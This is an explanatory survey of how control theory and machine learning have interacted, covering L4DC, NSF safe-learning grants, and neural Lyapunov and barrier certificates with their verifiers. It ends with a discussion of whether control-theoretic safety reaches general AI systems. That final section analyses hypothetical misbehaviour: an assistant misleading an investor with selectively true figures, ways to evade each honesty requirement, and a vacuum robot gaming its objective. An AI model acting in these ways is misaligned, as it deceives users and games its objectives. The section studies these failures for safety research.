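Control theory can also be hard for outsiders to read. In 2020 Recht called robust control, the study of controllers that tolerate errors in the model, "a rather encrypted literature". He meant that it contains a lot of mathematics but often doesn't make clear why a problem matters or what feedback cannot achieve. He wrote that young learning theorists were searching classic control textbooks for insights and not always finding them. He thanked John Doyle, who wrote the "There are none" abstract, for conversations about the problem, so at least one leading control theorist was willing to discuss it.

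The complaint was about robust control, and obscurity alone cannot explain which ideas machine-learning researchers ignored. In the same essay, Recht was baffled that so few of them analysed model predictive control, since its basic idea is very simple and its demonstrations were impressive. He conceded that its theory "gets very hairy very quickly".

Shared words can also mislead readers. Vernade and colleagues warn that "continuous" in control can describe a process that runs without restarts, whereas in reinforcement learning it usually means that states or actions vary smoothly. Control theorists and statisticians also independently discovered the principle of treating untried actions as promising, which underlies much of the theory of exploration. For these discoveries, Vernade and colleagues cite a 1982 paper on adaptive controllers for Markov chains and a 1985 statistics paper.

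Figures on departments, journals and employers are scarce, but the seven tutorial authors' biographies, published by the operations research society INFORMS, give some idea of the divide. Krstic edits *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, a leading control journal, and Florian Dörfler works in an automatic control laboratory. Martha White has been a programme co-chair of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Csaba Szepesvári leads a team at Google DeepMind, where Claire Vernade used to work, and Onno Eberhard has experience at Google Research and the engineering company Siemens. Seven people who chose to write together are a poor sample of two fields, but they show that a researcher from either side can hold senior posts without publishing in the other side's main venues.

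Funders are a less likely cause of the separation. The US Air Force helped operate the X-15 and paid for the project on neurons that Barto and Sutton joined. Recht credited programmes at the US Navy's research office and at DARPA, the US military's research agency, for supporting his 2018 survey of reinforcement learning, written for control researchers. He was more worried about researchers arguing over who owned the shared area, and suggested renaming it "Actionable Intelligence" so that they could stop.

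Researchers can reuse code from another field more easily than proofs. They can download a simulator and try an algorithm on it the same day, whereas using a stability theorem means checking its assumptions against a new plant. Control researchers have begun to supply benchmarks themselves. PMLR's *Proceedings of the 6th Annual Learning for Dynamics & Control Conference*, from 2024, includes Controlgym, a set of large control problems for testing reinforcement learning algorithms, which the control theorist Tamer Başar co-wrote. Buşoniu and colleagues warn that details left out of a deep reinforcement learning paper can affect performance more than the idea it tests, so it helps that shared code also makes results easier to check.

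### The Learning for Dynamics and Control conference

Controlgym appeared at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference (L4DC), which researchers founded to bring the communities together. MIT News' *IDSS hosts inaugural Learning for Dynamics and Control conference* describes the first meeting, at MIT in 2019. Recht, one of the organisers, said that researchers from machine learning, robotics and control had "all converged on a very similar set of research problems". The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the research offices of the US Air Force, Navy and Army sponsored the meeting. Every invited speaker accepted, and the largest room in the building was full until the end.

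L4DC's stated goal was "to create a new community of people that think rigorously across the disciplines". The 19 speakers included Sergey Levine and Emma Brunskill from reinforcement learning, Claire Tomlin and Manfred Morari from control, and Tsitsiklis, who had helped found neuro-dynamic programming. Annaswamy, Krstic and Lewis, three of the best-known researchers in adaptive control and ADP, were not among them.

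L4DC has lasted but has not grown much. ML Anthology lists 99 papers for 2020 (*L4DC 2020*, 2020) and 114 for 2023 (*L4DC 2023*, 2023), and PMLR's *Proceedings of The 8th Annual Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference* (2026) contains 106. The twelve conferences in Roytburg and Miller's study of AI safety and ethics together published about 17,000 papers a year, so a machine-learning researcher can easily have a full career without meeting anyone from L4DC.

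The table below shows how many of the 106 titles from 2026 name each subject. A paper can count in more than one row.

| Subject named in the title | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 15 |
| Barrier or Lyapunov functions, certification, safety filters, reachability or verification | 14 |
| Predictive control | 10 |
| Adaptive control, including adaptive versions of the linear quadratic regulator | 2 |
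| Adaptive dynamic programming | 0 |

Some of these papers combine the two standards of evidence. The longest, an 88-page paper by Benjamin Schiffer and Lucas Janson, is about how quickly a reinforcement learning program can approach the best controller for a linear plant while obeying safety constraints. Another, BarrierBench, is a benchmark that tests language models on safety verification. Predictive control, which Recht thought machine-learning researchers were neglecting in 2020, is now a regular topic.

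Adaptive control has a much smaller one, even though the organisers invited papers on it. The call for papers in L4DC's *8th Annual Learning for Dynamics & Control Conference* (2026) lists "safe reinforcement learning and safe adaptive control" as a single topic. One of the two adaptive control papers concerns the stability of certainty-equivalent control when the plant's parameters change over time. Its authors include Dörfler, who co-wrote the 2026 tutorial, and Melanie Zeilinger, who helped to organise the first L4DC, so it came from people already working in both fields.

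The organisers do not think they have finished bringing the fields together. On the 2026 conference page, they ask participants to avoid harsh criticism because it could drive people back to those they already know and leave the conference with "separate sub-clusters of people only interacting within their own fields".

### Public money for safe learning systems

DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to support continual assurance, in which engineers check a learning system during design and keep monitoring it in operation. In February 2023 the NSF followed with a broader programme, together with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for about 18 projects, with up to $1.5 million for each. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme as part of its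 work on risks from advanced AI.

The call for proposals let applicants support a safety claim with a mathematical proof, analysis backed by experiments, or both. They had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system and state the conditions under which it would hold. The larger projects also had to include experiments on an actual learning system. These rules addressed several complaints that each field makes about the other. But the NSF warned that guaranteeing a learned component's safety for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible", which is close to Amodei and colleagues' reason for setting formal verification aside.

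In October 2023 the NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million in total. Three use reinforcement learning, and two aim to keep generative AI within intended limits. Another, at the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley, studies how to weigh the risk of collecting data during operation against the value of learning from it, which is the dual control problem Feldbaum described in 1960. A project led by the University of Illinois is building a system that adapts to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles. The public summaries, each only a sentence or two long, don't mention adaptive control, ADP or Lyapunov functions, but the Illinois and Pennsylvania projects may well use such methods.

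A second round of awards followed. CPS-VO, an online hub for researchers on computer-controlled physical systems, lists one of them, to George Mason University for testing and repairing autonomous vehicle software. The NSF has since archived the programme.

### What crossed over, and under which name

Control as a whole has moved closer to machine learning. In 1991 Sutton and colleagues went to the American Control Conference to explain what reinforcement learning was. The 2025 meeting's contents list on dblp, a database of computer science publications, has six reinforcement learning papers in a row. A year after helping to found L4DC, though, Recht thought that joint work had given the communities a common language but few promising ways to improve large autonomous systems.

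ADP's count in the table is zero partly because of how papers are labeled. Zhong-Ping Jiang, who co-developed two of the four algorithms that Wallace and Si tested, co-wrote a 2023 L4DC paper whose title calls the work "A Reinforcement Learning Look" at a classical control problem. Vamvoudakis, who co-developed another, is among the many people credited on the editorial for *The Second Annual Conference on Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2020). ADP researchers have joined the shared community, and some of their work appears there as reinforcement learning. A count of titles therefore understates ADP's presence, but it also suggests that newcomers may never learn that there is a separate literature with its own stability theorems.

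Other researchers changed subject when they crossed over. Vrabie, who developed integral reinforcement learning with Lewis, has a paper in the 2026 proceedings on designing a plant and its controller together. Krstic's 2025 paper in PMLR's *Proceedings of the 7th Annual Learning for Dynamics & Control Conference* uses neural networks to control plants with delays. Neither title mentions ADP or adaptive control.

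Seven years after the first L4DC, barrier functions, reachability and predictive control appear often and adaptive control hardly at all. If mutual unfamiliarity had been the only obstacle, contact should have helped adaptive control to some degree too. Nobody has compared these shares with those in control journals, so two papers in 106 may partly reflect adaptive control's share of control research as a whole. There is also a technical reason to expect the difference. An engineer can add a barrier function or a reachability check to almost any controller, including a trained neural network. Model-reference adaptive control supplies the controller itself and needs a plant whose equations have a known form, so it is less useful to a researcher who wants to keep a trained policy.

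A weaker version of the cultural explanation still holds. L4DC meets for only a few days a year, and the NSF programme funded two rounds of projects. Neither changed what journal editors, machine-learning conferences or employers reward. A young researcher who spent three years extending an adaptive control theorem to deep networks would still need control theorists to accept the proof or machine-learning researchers to accept the benchmark scores.

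## Neural certificates: what joint work has achieved

The most developed joint work between the two fields is on *neural certificates*, which are Lyapunov functions, barrier functions or similar proof objects represented by neural networks. Training a network to meet the required conditions at many sampled states is much easier than constructing a Lyapunov function by hand, but the network may still violate those conditions between the samples. So after a training program produces a candidate certificate, usually together with a policy, a separate program called a *verifier* tries to prove that the conditions hold at every state.

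Gao's *Correct-by-Learning Methods for Reliable Control* states the problem as a logical formula: there exist a certificate V and a controller g such that the certificate's conditions hold for every state x. Machine learning is good at finding V and g. To prove that the conditions hold for every state, researchers turned to control theory and formal verification.

### Predecessors from 1993 to 2017

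Long and Bayoumi presented Lyapunov functions modelled by neural networks at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in 1993. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) begins its history of the field in 1994 with Prokhorov, whose method did not scale. In 2005 Serpen framed the search for a Lyapunov function as the kind of optimisation problem that researchers solve today, but neither Prokhorov nor Serpen demonstrated a learned certificate. Noroozi and colleagues did so in 2008, for simple systems with two or three state variables.

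Dawson and colleagues write that neural certificates were "rediscovered" after the neural network boom of the mid-2010s, and Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti use the same word in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022). The reference lists of two important papers support this account. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020, first presented in 2019) cites 26 works, none of which is a neural Lyapunov paper from the 1990s. It does cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on what keeps deep reinforcement learning out of practical control. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) cites Lyapunov himself but not Prokhorov.

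Neither paper also cites Perkins and Barto's 2002 work, which is more surprising because Barto was a founder of reinforcement learning and the method addresses the danger that Q-learning had left unresolved. An engineer first designs several controllers that all lower the same Lyapunov function. The learning program then chooses only which of them to run at each moment.

Suppose a plant's next state is 1.2s + a, and the learning program can choose any action a = −ks with k between 0.5 and 1.9. The next state then always lies between −0.7s and 0.7s, so s² falls by more than half at every step. The program can use almost any learning algorithm and explore at random from the start, and the plant remains stable. But somebody has to supply the Lyapunov function (here s²) and the controllers, which is the hard part for most plants.

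Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause (2017) instead removed the requirement that the designer know the plant accurately. Their method starts with a Lyapunov function, a rough model and a policy that is safe in a small region. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the next state and gives an error range for each prediction. The method certifies the largest region in which the Lyapunov function would fall even in the worst case within those ranges. It then experiments at the points in that region where its predictions are least certain, which narrows the ranges and lets it certify a larger region.

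Suppose the controller a = −0.7s would take the state from s to 0.5s, but an unknown effect may add or subtract up to 0.1s². For positive s, the state certainly gets closer to zero if 0.5s + 0.1s² is less than s, which holds for s below 5. If experiments inside that region halve the uncertainty, the limit moves to 10. Expanding the region this way directly addresses the 2016 problem of safe exploration, but the guarantee holds only with high probability and requires the unknown effect to be smooth. Berkenkamp and colleagues also checked their conditions on a grid of states, so the method suits plants with few state variables.

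In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) date most of the literature on their subject from 2017.

### Barrier functions and contraction metrics

In continuous time, a barrier function h, positive in the safe region and negative in the forbidden one, must satisfy

h' ≥ −γh

for some positive number γ. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks as h does and reaches zero at the boundary, so the state cannot cross.

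For the plant x' = x + u, with states above 5 forbidden, h = 5 − x and γ = 2, the condition is u ≤ 10 − 3x. At x = 1 the controller may apply anything up to 7, but at x = 4 it may apply at most −2. If a learned policy outputs 1 at x = 4, a safety filter based on h applies −2 instead. With several state variables, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each moment to find the permitted action closest to the policy's output.

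If the actuator's input is limited to between −4 and 4, this function no longer works, because it requires an input of −5 at x = 5. The function h = 4 − x works, because an input of −4 is just enough to hold the state at 4. We can find the right boundary by inspection in this example. For a robot with a dozen state variables, the boundary depends on all the positions and speeds together, so a trained network becomes useful.

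A designer can add a Lyapunov condition to the same optimisation problem, so that the filter also steers the robot towards its goal. The barrier condition normally takes priority when the two conflict, which can leave a robot stuck behind an obstacle. Dawson and colleagues describe a wheeled robot that suspends the Lyapunov condition while it goes round an obstacle. Its two learned functions take laser range readings and the direction of the goal as inputs, so the robot could cross rooms that were not used in training. In a laboratory test it avoided an obstacle that somebody threw in front of it.

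A *contraction metric* certifies tracking. A proof about one target state is of limited use for a car whose path changes from trip to trip, so the engineer instead shows that the distance between two nearby trajectories shrinks. With the controller u = −2.414x + r, the example plant obeys x' = −1.414x + r. For any command r, the gap d between two runs under that command obeys d' = −1.414d, so it falls to 24 per cent of its size in one unit of time. A steady disturbance of 1 pushes the plant at most 0.71 off its path in the long run.

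In a nonlinear plant, the ordinary distance between two trajectories may grow for a while before it shrinks. Researchers therefore train a network M(x) to define a distance that depends on the state x, so that a small gap δ between trajectories has squared length δᵀM(x)δ. If this length shrinks at a steady rate everywhere, the controller can track any path the plant is able to follow.

### Training the policy and certificate together

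Dawson and colleagues credit Chang and colleagues with the first method that trains a controller and its Lyapunov function together. It works as follows:

1. Start with the linear quadratic controller for small movements around the target, and a random network V.
2. Sample states and give each one a penalty for every condition it breaks.
3. Adjust the controller and V by gradient descent to reduce the average penalty.
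4. Ask the verifier for a state that breaks a condition. If it finds one, add that state to the samples and return to step 3. If it proves that none exists, stop.

The penalty at a state x is

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V'(x)) + V(0)²

where V' is the rate at which V changes as the plant moves. Suppose the plant is x' = x + u, the controller is u = −kx and V is fixed at x². Then V' = 2(1 − k)x². If k starts at 0.5, too weak to stabilise the plant, the penalty at x = 2 is 4, and it falls by 8 for each unit that k rises. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves k to 1.3. V' is now −2.4, and the penalty is gone. The program needed no reward and no examples of good actions.

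A penalty of zero on the samples is weak evidence that a certificate is valid. Dawson and colleagues train their pendulum certificate on 10,000 sampled states. If the violations filled one part in 100,000 of the state space, a random sample of that size would miss them all about 90 per cent of the time. A network that outputs zero everywhere also has zero penalty but proves nothing. The verifier detects both faults, and its counterexamples identify states where the network needs more training. Machine-learning researchers apply the same idea by training an image classifier on pictures it misclassifies.

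A certificate also doesn't apply to a trajectory that leaves the region the verifier checked. The certified region is therefore a set of states with V below some level c that fits inside the checked region. If the verifier has checked a square of side 2 centred on the target and V = x₁² + 25x₂², the largest such set is a thin ellipse that covers 16 per cent of the square. The *region of attraction* is the full set of starting states from which the plant reaches its target, and researchers often judge a method by how much of that region they can certify.

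### How a verifier checks every state

The simplest verifier checks a grid of points and uses the *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how steeply the condition can change between them. If the constant is 10 and every point satisfies the condition with a margin of 0.05, the condition must hold within 0.005 of each point, measured along each axis. The points can then be 0.01 apart, so a region with sides of length 2 needs 200 points per axis. That is 40,000 points for two state variables and 6.4 × 10¹³ for six. At a billion points a second, the check would take 18 hours for six variables and more than 100 billion years for twelve.

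Other verifiers avoid a fixed grid. The network sizes in this table come from a survey by Dawson and colleagues and a paper by Mathiesen and colleagues, both from 2022.

| Verifier | Method | Functions it suits | Demonstrated network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solver, such as dReal | searches for a state that breaks the condition | smooth nonlinear functions | up to about 30 neurons |
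| Mixed-integer programming | treats each neuron's on–off switch as a yes-or-no variable | networks and plants made of linear pieces | 16 neurons for one certificate; under 200 in general-purpose tools |
| Bound propagation | bounds the condition over a box of states and splits the box if the bound is too loose | most networks built from standard operations | three layers of 128 neurons |

dReal's two answers differ in strength. If it reports that no state breaks the condition, none does. If it reports a violation, the violation may come from its numerical tolerance, which is harmless in training because the program merely gains an extra sample.

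A small example shows how bound propagation works. Suppose the verifier must prove that x − x² + 0.1 is positive for every x between 0 and 1. The crudest method bounds each term separately. Since x is at least 0 and x² is at most 1, the total is at least −0.9, which is too low to prove the claim. The verifier then repeatedly splits the interval and bounds each part, succeeding with six pieces. A better method replaces x² with a straight line that bounds it from above. On this interval that line is x, so the total is at least x − x + 0.1 = 0.1, which proves the claim without splitting.

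*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier does this for whole networks. The verifier passes straight-line bounds through every operation in the policy, the plant and the certificate, and processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Machine-learning researchers had developed such tools to prove properties of neural networks, including resistance to adversarial examples.

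In 2025 Li and colleagues checked a certificate for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, in 4 seconds with alpha-beta-CROWN and in nearly 11 hours with dReal. Across six such tests, alpha-beta-CROWN was between 30 and 10,000 times as fast. The verifiers' annual contest now includes a stability benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a task in which verifiers must certify a neural controller for a simulated drone.

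### Pendulums, carts and drones

Chang and colleagues' method took 26 seconds on the pendulum, including training. dReal confirmed that the conditions held at every state within distance 6 of the target, except in a tiny ball around it. The standard polynomial method certified only an ellipse 1.75 long and 1.2 wide. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because its certified region has to fit within that distance of the target. Across their examples, Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300 to 600 per cent larger than those of a linear quadratic controller.

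Harder plants took longer. A ducted fan with six state variables took 25 minutes, and a two-link balancing robot with four took nearly two hours. For both, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

In 2025 Li and colleagues called the 2019 method's convergence guarantee unsound because the method doesn't ensure that the learned controller holds the plant still at the target. Suppose the target is zero and the controlled plant obeys x' = −x + 0.1, where 0.1 is a small leftover push from the controller. V = x²/2 falls at every state more than 0.1 from zero, so a verifier that ignores a ball of radius 0.2, the size Chang and colleagues used for the pendulum, would accept it. But the plant settles at 0.1. The check still proves uniform ultimate boundedness, because the state enters the ball and stays there.

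The next methods came from teams that included roboticists and machine-learning researchers. In 2021 Hongkai Dai, Russ Tedrake and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to train and check certificates for a pendulum and simulated drones. In 2024 Lujie Yang, Dai, Tedrake and others worked with specialists in neural network verification. They used a quick gradient search to find counterexamples during training and ran the slow formal check with alpha-beta-CROWN only at the end. They also certified controllers that receive measurements of only some state variables and estimate the rest.

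Li and colleagues' 2025 method uses a theorem of the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov to find how far the region of attraction extends. Zubov's function W is 0 at the target and rises to exactly 1 at the region's edge. One way to construct it is to take the undiscounted cost-to-go, which becomes infinite at the edge, and compress it with the tanh function so that infinity becomes 1. The plant x' = −x + x³, for example, returns to zero only from states between −1 and 1. If cost accumulates at the rate x², the cost-to-go is −½ ln(1 − x²), and its tanh is

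W = x²/(2 − x²)

This equals 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9 and 1 at x = 1.

During training, the program samples states inside its current estimate of the region and near its edge. It also enlarges the training area to cover the states that successful trajectories reach. A second stage removes counterexamples. The table compares the resulting volumes with those from the best earlier method in the same tests. Volumes for different plants have different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

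| Plant | State variables | Earlier volume | New volume | Strongest check on the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | formal proof, 4 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | formal proof, 21 hours |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | a gradient search found no counterexample |
| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | simulated flights |

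The largest volumes are the least well supported. For the six-variable drone, alpha-beta-CROWN took 58 hours to prove only that the state never leaves a smaller region. Verification is difficult partly because Li and colleagues model time as continuous, so the verifier has to bound products of V's partial derivatives and the plant's rates of change, and linear bounds fit products poorly. The earlier methods avoid those products by using discrete time steps.

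The twelve-variable drone has no valid certificate, because longer searches often still found states that broke the conditions. All of the more than one million simulated flights reached the target. If the flights were independent, the failure rate would be below about three in a million with 95 per cent confidence. This is strong evidence about the simulated drone, but it is not a proof, and deep reinforcement learning researchers already had evidence of this kind.

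Wallace and Si's four adaptive dynamic programming (ADP) algorithms had all failed to improve a controller for the pole on a cart. The comparison with Li and colleagues is unfair, since they knew the equations exactly and could sample any state. But their method has much in common with ADP. They learn a compressed cost-to-go with a form of the Bellman equation and an actor–critic design, then use it as a Lyapunov function. They cite neither Werbos's work nor any of the four algorithms.

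Dawson and colleagues say it is an open question which reward functions make the value function a Lyapunov function. ADP researchers already had part of the answer, because the undiscounted costs they use can do this.

Two papers improve other steps. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds V so that it is positive away from the target by design, which leaves the verifier fewer conditions to check, and enlarges the certified region after training. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) certifies six simulated systems under disturbances that may grow with the state, but reports that the computation needed for verification still rises rapidly with the number of state variables.

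### Random disturbances and large groups of robots

Many real disturbances are random and have no firm upper limit. If a gust can be arbitrarily strong, the chance of an accident over unlimited time is 100 per cent, so a certificate has to give a probability over a fixed period. For this, researchers use a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 in the forbidden region. If B starts no higher than b, and its expected value rises by at most c per step, then

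chance of entering the forbidden region within H steps ≤ b + cH

When c is zero, B is a *supermartingale*, meaning its expected next value never exceeds its present one. Chow's functions limited the expected total cost, whereas B limits the chance of any violation.

Suppose the controlled plant's next state is 0.5s plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, states 5 or more from zero are forbidden, and B = s²/25. If the plant starts within 1 of zero, B is initially at most 0.04. The noise adds at most 0.0016 to the expected value of B at each step, so the probability of reaching a forbidden state within 50 steps is at most 0.04 + 0.08, or 12 per cent, and the plant stays safe with a probability of at least 88 per cent. With normally distributed noise, the true probability of staying safe is almost exactly 100 per cent, because the state rarely moves more than 1 from zero once it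 has settled. A trained B can have a better shape than this parabola and give a tighter bound.

Mathiesen and colleagues' neural barrier function certified that a model of a road vehicle would stay safe with a probability of at least 87 per cent. The polynomial method either returned a bound of zero or ran out of computing resources. Their method is a clear advance, but 87 per cent is too low for a real car, and the bound could be low either because the modelled car is unsafe or because the proof underestimates its safety. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) had earlier trained neural supermartingales to prove that a noisy system reaches its target with probability 1, which is a different property from safety.

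In 2021 Zengyi Qin, Chuchu Fan and colleagues trained a single barrier function for groups of robots. Each robot applies it to itself and its neighbours, so the network does not grow with the group. They used it to control more than 1,000 simulated robots. Dawson and colleagues, who include Fan, call the result "provably safe" but say the proof is statistical. The method checks the barrier conditions with some margin at many sampled states and infers that they probably hold elsewhere.

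### Certificates proposed by language models

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, replace the neural certificate with a formula that a language model writes. In one of their examples, the plant has two state variables, starts within 0.6 of the origin, and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and the barrier function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle. The starting states lie inside this circle and the forbidden disc lies outside it, so the only difficult step is to show that the plant always moves inwards when it reaches the circle.

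A satisfiability solver ran out of time on that step because the plant's equations contain a cosine. The program then prompted a language model to write a proof in Lean, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The first two attempts contained errors. Lean accepted the third, which shows that the barrier function rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

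The program verified certificates for 81 of 105 test problems. It verified 63 on the first attempt and the other 18 with the help of counterexamples and error messages. It verified 57 when it used only satisfiability solvers and 60 when it used only Lean. The full run took two and a half hours.

Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from five earlier programs, most of which train neural networks. The programs verified 19 of the 51 problems that at least one of them could handle, but by their own standards, which often ignore a ball around the target or allow a small numerical tolerance. Only 11 of the 19 passed the exact conditions. The failures show that "verified" has had several meanings in this literature, not that the plants are unstable. The language model's program verified 40 of the 51, though it missed two that the earlier programs had solved.

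Its other advantage is that a person can read a formula such as 1 − x₁² − x₂² and see which region it protects, which is impossible with a network of several hundred neurons. But the formula has to be simple enough for a language model to guess, and some plants may have no simple certificate.

Cao and colleagues also show how rarely researchers had tested problems with many dimensions. Of 233 published test problems, only 80 were distinct and suitable, and seven of those had five or more state variables. Cao and colleagues raised that number to 25 by adding harder versions and new problems of their own.

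### Limits of a proof about a model

In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer complained that Chang and colleagues' paper did not address unknown dynamics, "e.g. a real robot", or abrupt dynamics such as legged walking. None of the formally verified plants described above is a legged robot.

Later work has partly answered the complaint about unknown dynamics. In 2022, Zhou, Quartz and colleagues trained one network to imitate an unknown plant and another to certify a controller for it (*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*). *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) designs a controller for an iron ball held up by a magnet, using recorded data in place of the unknown numbers in the system's equations, and verifies the certificate with dReal. In both cases, the proof applies to the real plant only if the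 error in the learned model is within the assumed bound. In the 2026 verification contest, the drone's motion is modeled by a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's equations, so a certificate for the network does not automatically apply to the equations or to a real drone.

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions that such proofs usually make: the system has the correct positions of the relevant objects, its designers know what every vehicle involved might do, and the physical model predicts the effects accurately. Their example is a car approaching a stop sign. A car travelling at v metres per second that can brake at b metres per second squared needs v²/2b metres to stop. At 20 metres per second with b = 5, that is 40 metres, so a controller that always starts braking at least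 40 metres before the sign is provably safe. The proof is valid, but it assumes b = 5, and if rain reduces b to 4, a car that starts braking 40 metres before the sign needs 50 metres to stop and passes the sign by 10.

Fulton and colleagues recommend that the system check its model against events while it runs, rather than that designers rely on testing, because even a small change to the software would mean starting the tests again. Dawson and colleagues suggest a simple version for certificates, in which a monitor tracks how V or h actually changes. If V rises when the proof requires it to fall, the system switches to a fail-safe mode. This can make even an unverified certificate useful, if the fail-safe mode works and the monitor raises the alarm early enough.

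An engineer can also train a certificate to cover a stated range of masses or disturbances, though this makes the system behave more cautiously. Errors in measuring the state are harder to cover. A stricter barrier condition can allow for them if their size has a known limit, but in 2022 Dawson and colleagues knew of no published work that had trained a barrier function to meet that condition.

Most neural certificates cover a policy that has finished learning, whereas the proof in model-reference adaptive control remains valid while the controller's settings change. Chang's V, like most later certificates, depends only on the plant's state. If the policy or the plant changes, someone has to check the certificate again, a check that took 21 hours for the pole on a cart. Some researchers instead keep the old certificate and learn a correction for the difference between the model and the machine.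 Dawson and colleagues describe a simulated two-legged walker with 14 state variables that adapted this way after its designers changed the mass of every link.

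## Whether control-theoretic safety reaches general AI systems

Every neural certificate starts from a list of state variables, equations for how they change, and a region the state must reach or avoid. For a drone, an engineer can write down all three. Alignment researchers worry about harms such as deception, manipulation and the loss of human control, and nobody has agreed on state variables for any of these, let alone a region to avoid. This is the deepest disagreement between the two traditions, because a control-theoretic proof can cover a harm only if someone can write it as a condition on the state.

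### What a verification theorem promises

In their 2015 agenda, Russell and colleagues gave the general form of such a theorem: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A system with a valid proof can still do harm if an assumption is false or the requirements leave out something people care about.

Suppose a drone must not hit a wall. The state is its distance from the wall, and the requirement is that this distance stays above zero. The drone can retreat at 3 metres per second, and the engineer assumes that the wind never pushes it towards the wall at more than 2. Under that assumption, a short proof shows that the drone can always back away. If a gust reaches 4 metres per second, the assumption is false, and the drone drifts into the wall even while retreating at full speed. The requirement can also be wrong. If the engineer measured the distance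 from the drone's centre and the rotors stick out by 0.4 metres, a drone hovering at 0.3 metres satisfies the requirement but still breaks a rotor. The engineer can correct both mistakes by measuring the wind and the drone.

Now suppose an assistant must not mislead its user, who asks about an investment fund. The assistant replies that the fund gained 10 per cent in four of the last five years. This is true, but the fund lost 60 per cent in the other year and is down 41 per cent overall. A rule against false statements would not catch this answer, and the obvious alternatives have gaps too:

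| Requirement | What the designer must be able to model or measure | How the assistant could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement is true | The facts | By selecting true statements that leave a false impression |
| The assistant never states what it believes to be false | The assistant's beliefs | By omission, or by being wrong |
| The user's beliefs are accurate afterwards | How this user interprets answers | In any case where the model of the user is wrong |
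| Users rate the answer as honest | The ratings | With pleasant answers that users can't check |

Russell and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the requirement itself, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to compare it with. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. Anyone watching the robot would notice, but an investor misled by an assistant may never find out, so a bad requirement can remain in place much longer for an assistant than for a drone.

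### Alignment as a control problem

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research should adopt formal control theory anyway. Perrier objects that much of the research consists of hard-to-generalise observations about particular models, and that nobody has a systematic way to work out how one safeguard affects another. For instance, poor training data can undermine a good output filter. Perrier proposes a stack of ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour to regulation, and describes what engineers can measure and change at each layer.

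A toy model connects two of the layers. The state is the network's weights, the control input is the training update, and the output is a score, such as toxicity, that equals a fixed linear function of the weights plus noise. Choosing updates to minimise both squared error and squared update size is a linear quadratic problem, which has a standard solution. With one weight, and squared update size counted ten times as heavily as squared error, the best controller removes 27 per cent of the remaining error at each step.

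The toy model shows what a formal treatment would look like, but it leaves out the hard parts. It treats the toxicity of a network's output as a fixed weighted sum of the network's weights, which isn't true of real networks, and it relies on a toxicity score that somebody else has to define. The solution is also a type of controller that Doyle showed in 1978 to have no guaranteed tolerance for modelling error, which is a problem because the model is so rough.

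Another way to apply control theory is to reinterpret what AI companies already do. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes alignment as either keeping a network within safe limits or making it track a desired trajectory. On this view, when a language model is trained from human preferences, it is the plant (the system being controlled), and the reward model supplies the feedback. The comparison is accurate, and it also shows a weakness in this kind of training. A feedback loop regulates whatever its sensor measures, so a thermostat that reads 3 degrees too high keeps a room 3 degrees too cold, however well the rest of the loop works. Errors in the reward model can likewise carry over to the language model.

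### Human–AI interaction as a game

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) is the most complete attempt to supply the missing state. It uses the AI's internal representation of the interaction as the state, such as the numbers into which a chatbot encodes the conversation so far. It distinguishes a person's values, which the AI should try to satisfy as well as possible, from critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, which the AI must never violate. The failure set contains the internal states in which the AI assesses that it may have violated such a need.

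They then set up a game in which the AI chooses what to say and an imaginary opponent chooses the worst response a person might plausibly give. A state is safe if the AI has a policy that avoids the failure set whatever the opponent does. Control engineers use the same kind of analysis to keep aircraft apart.

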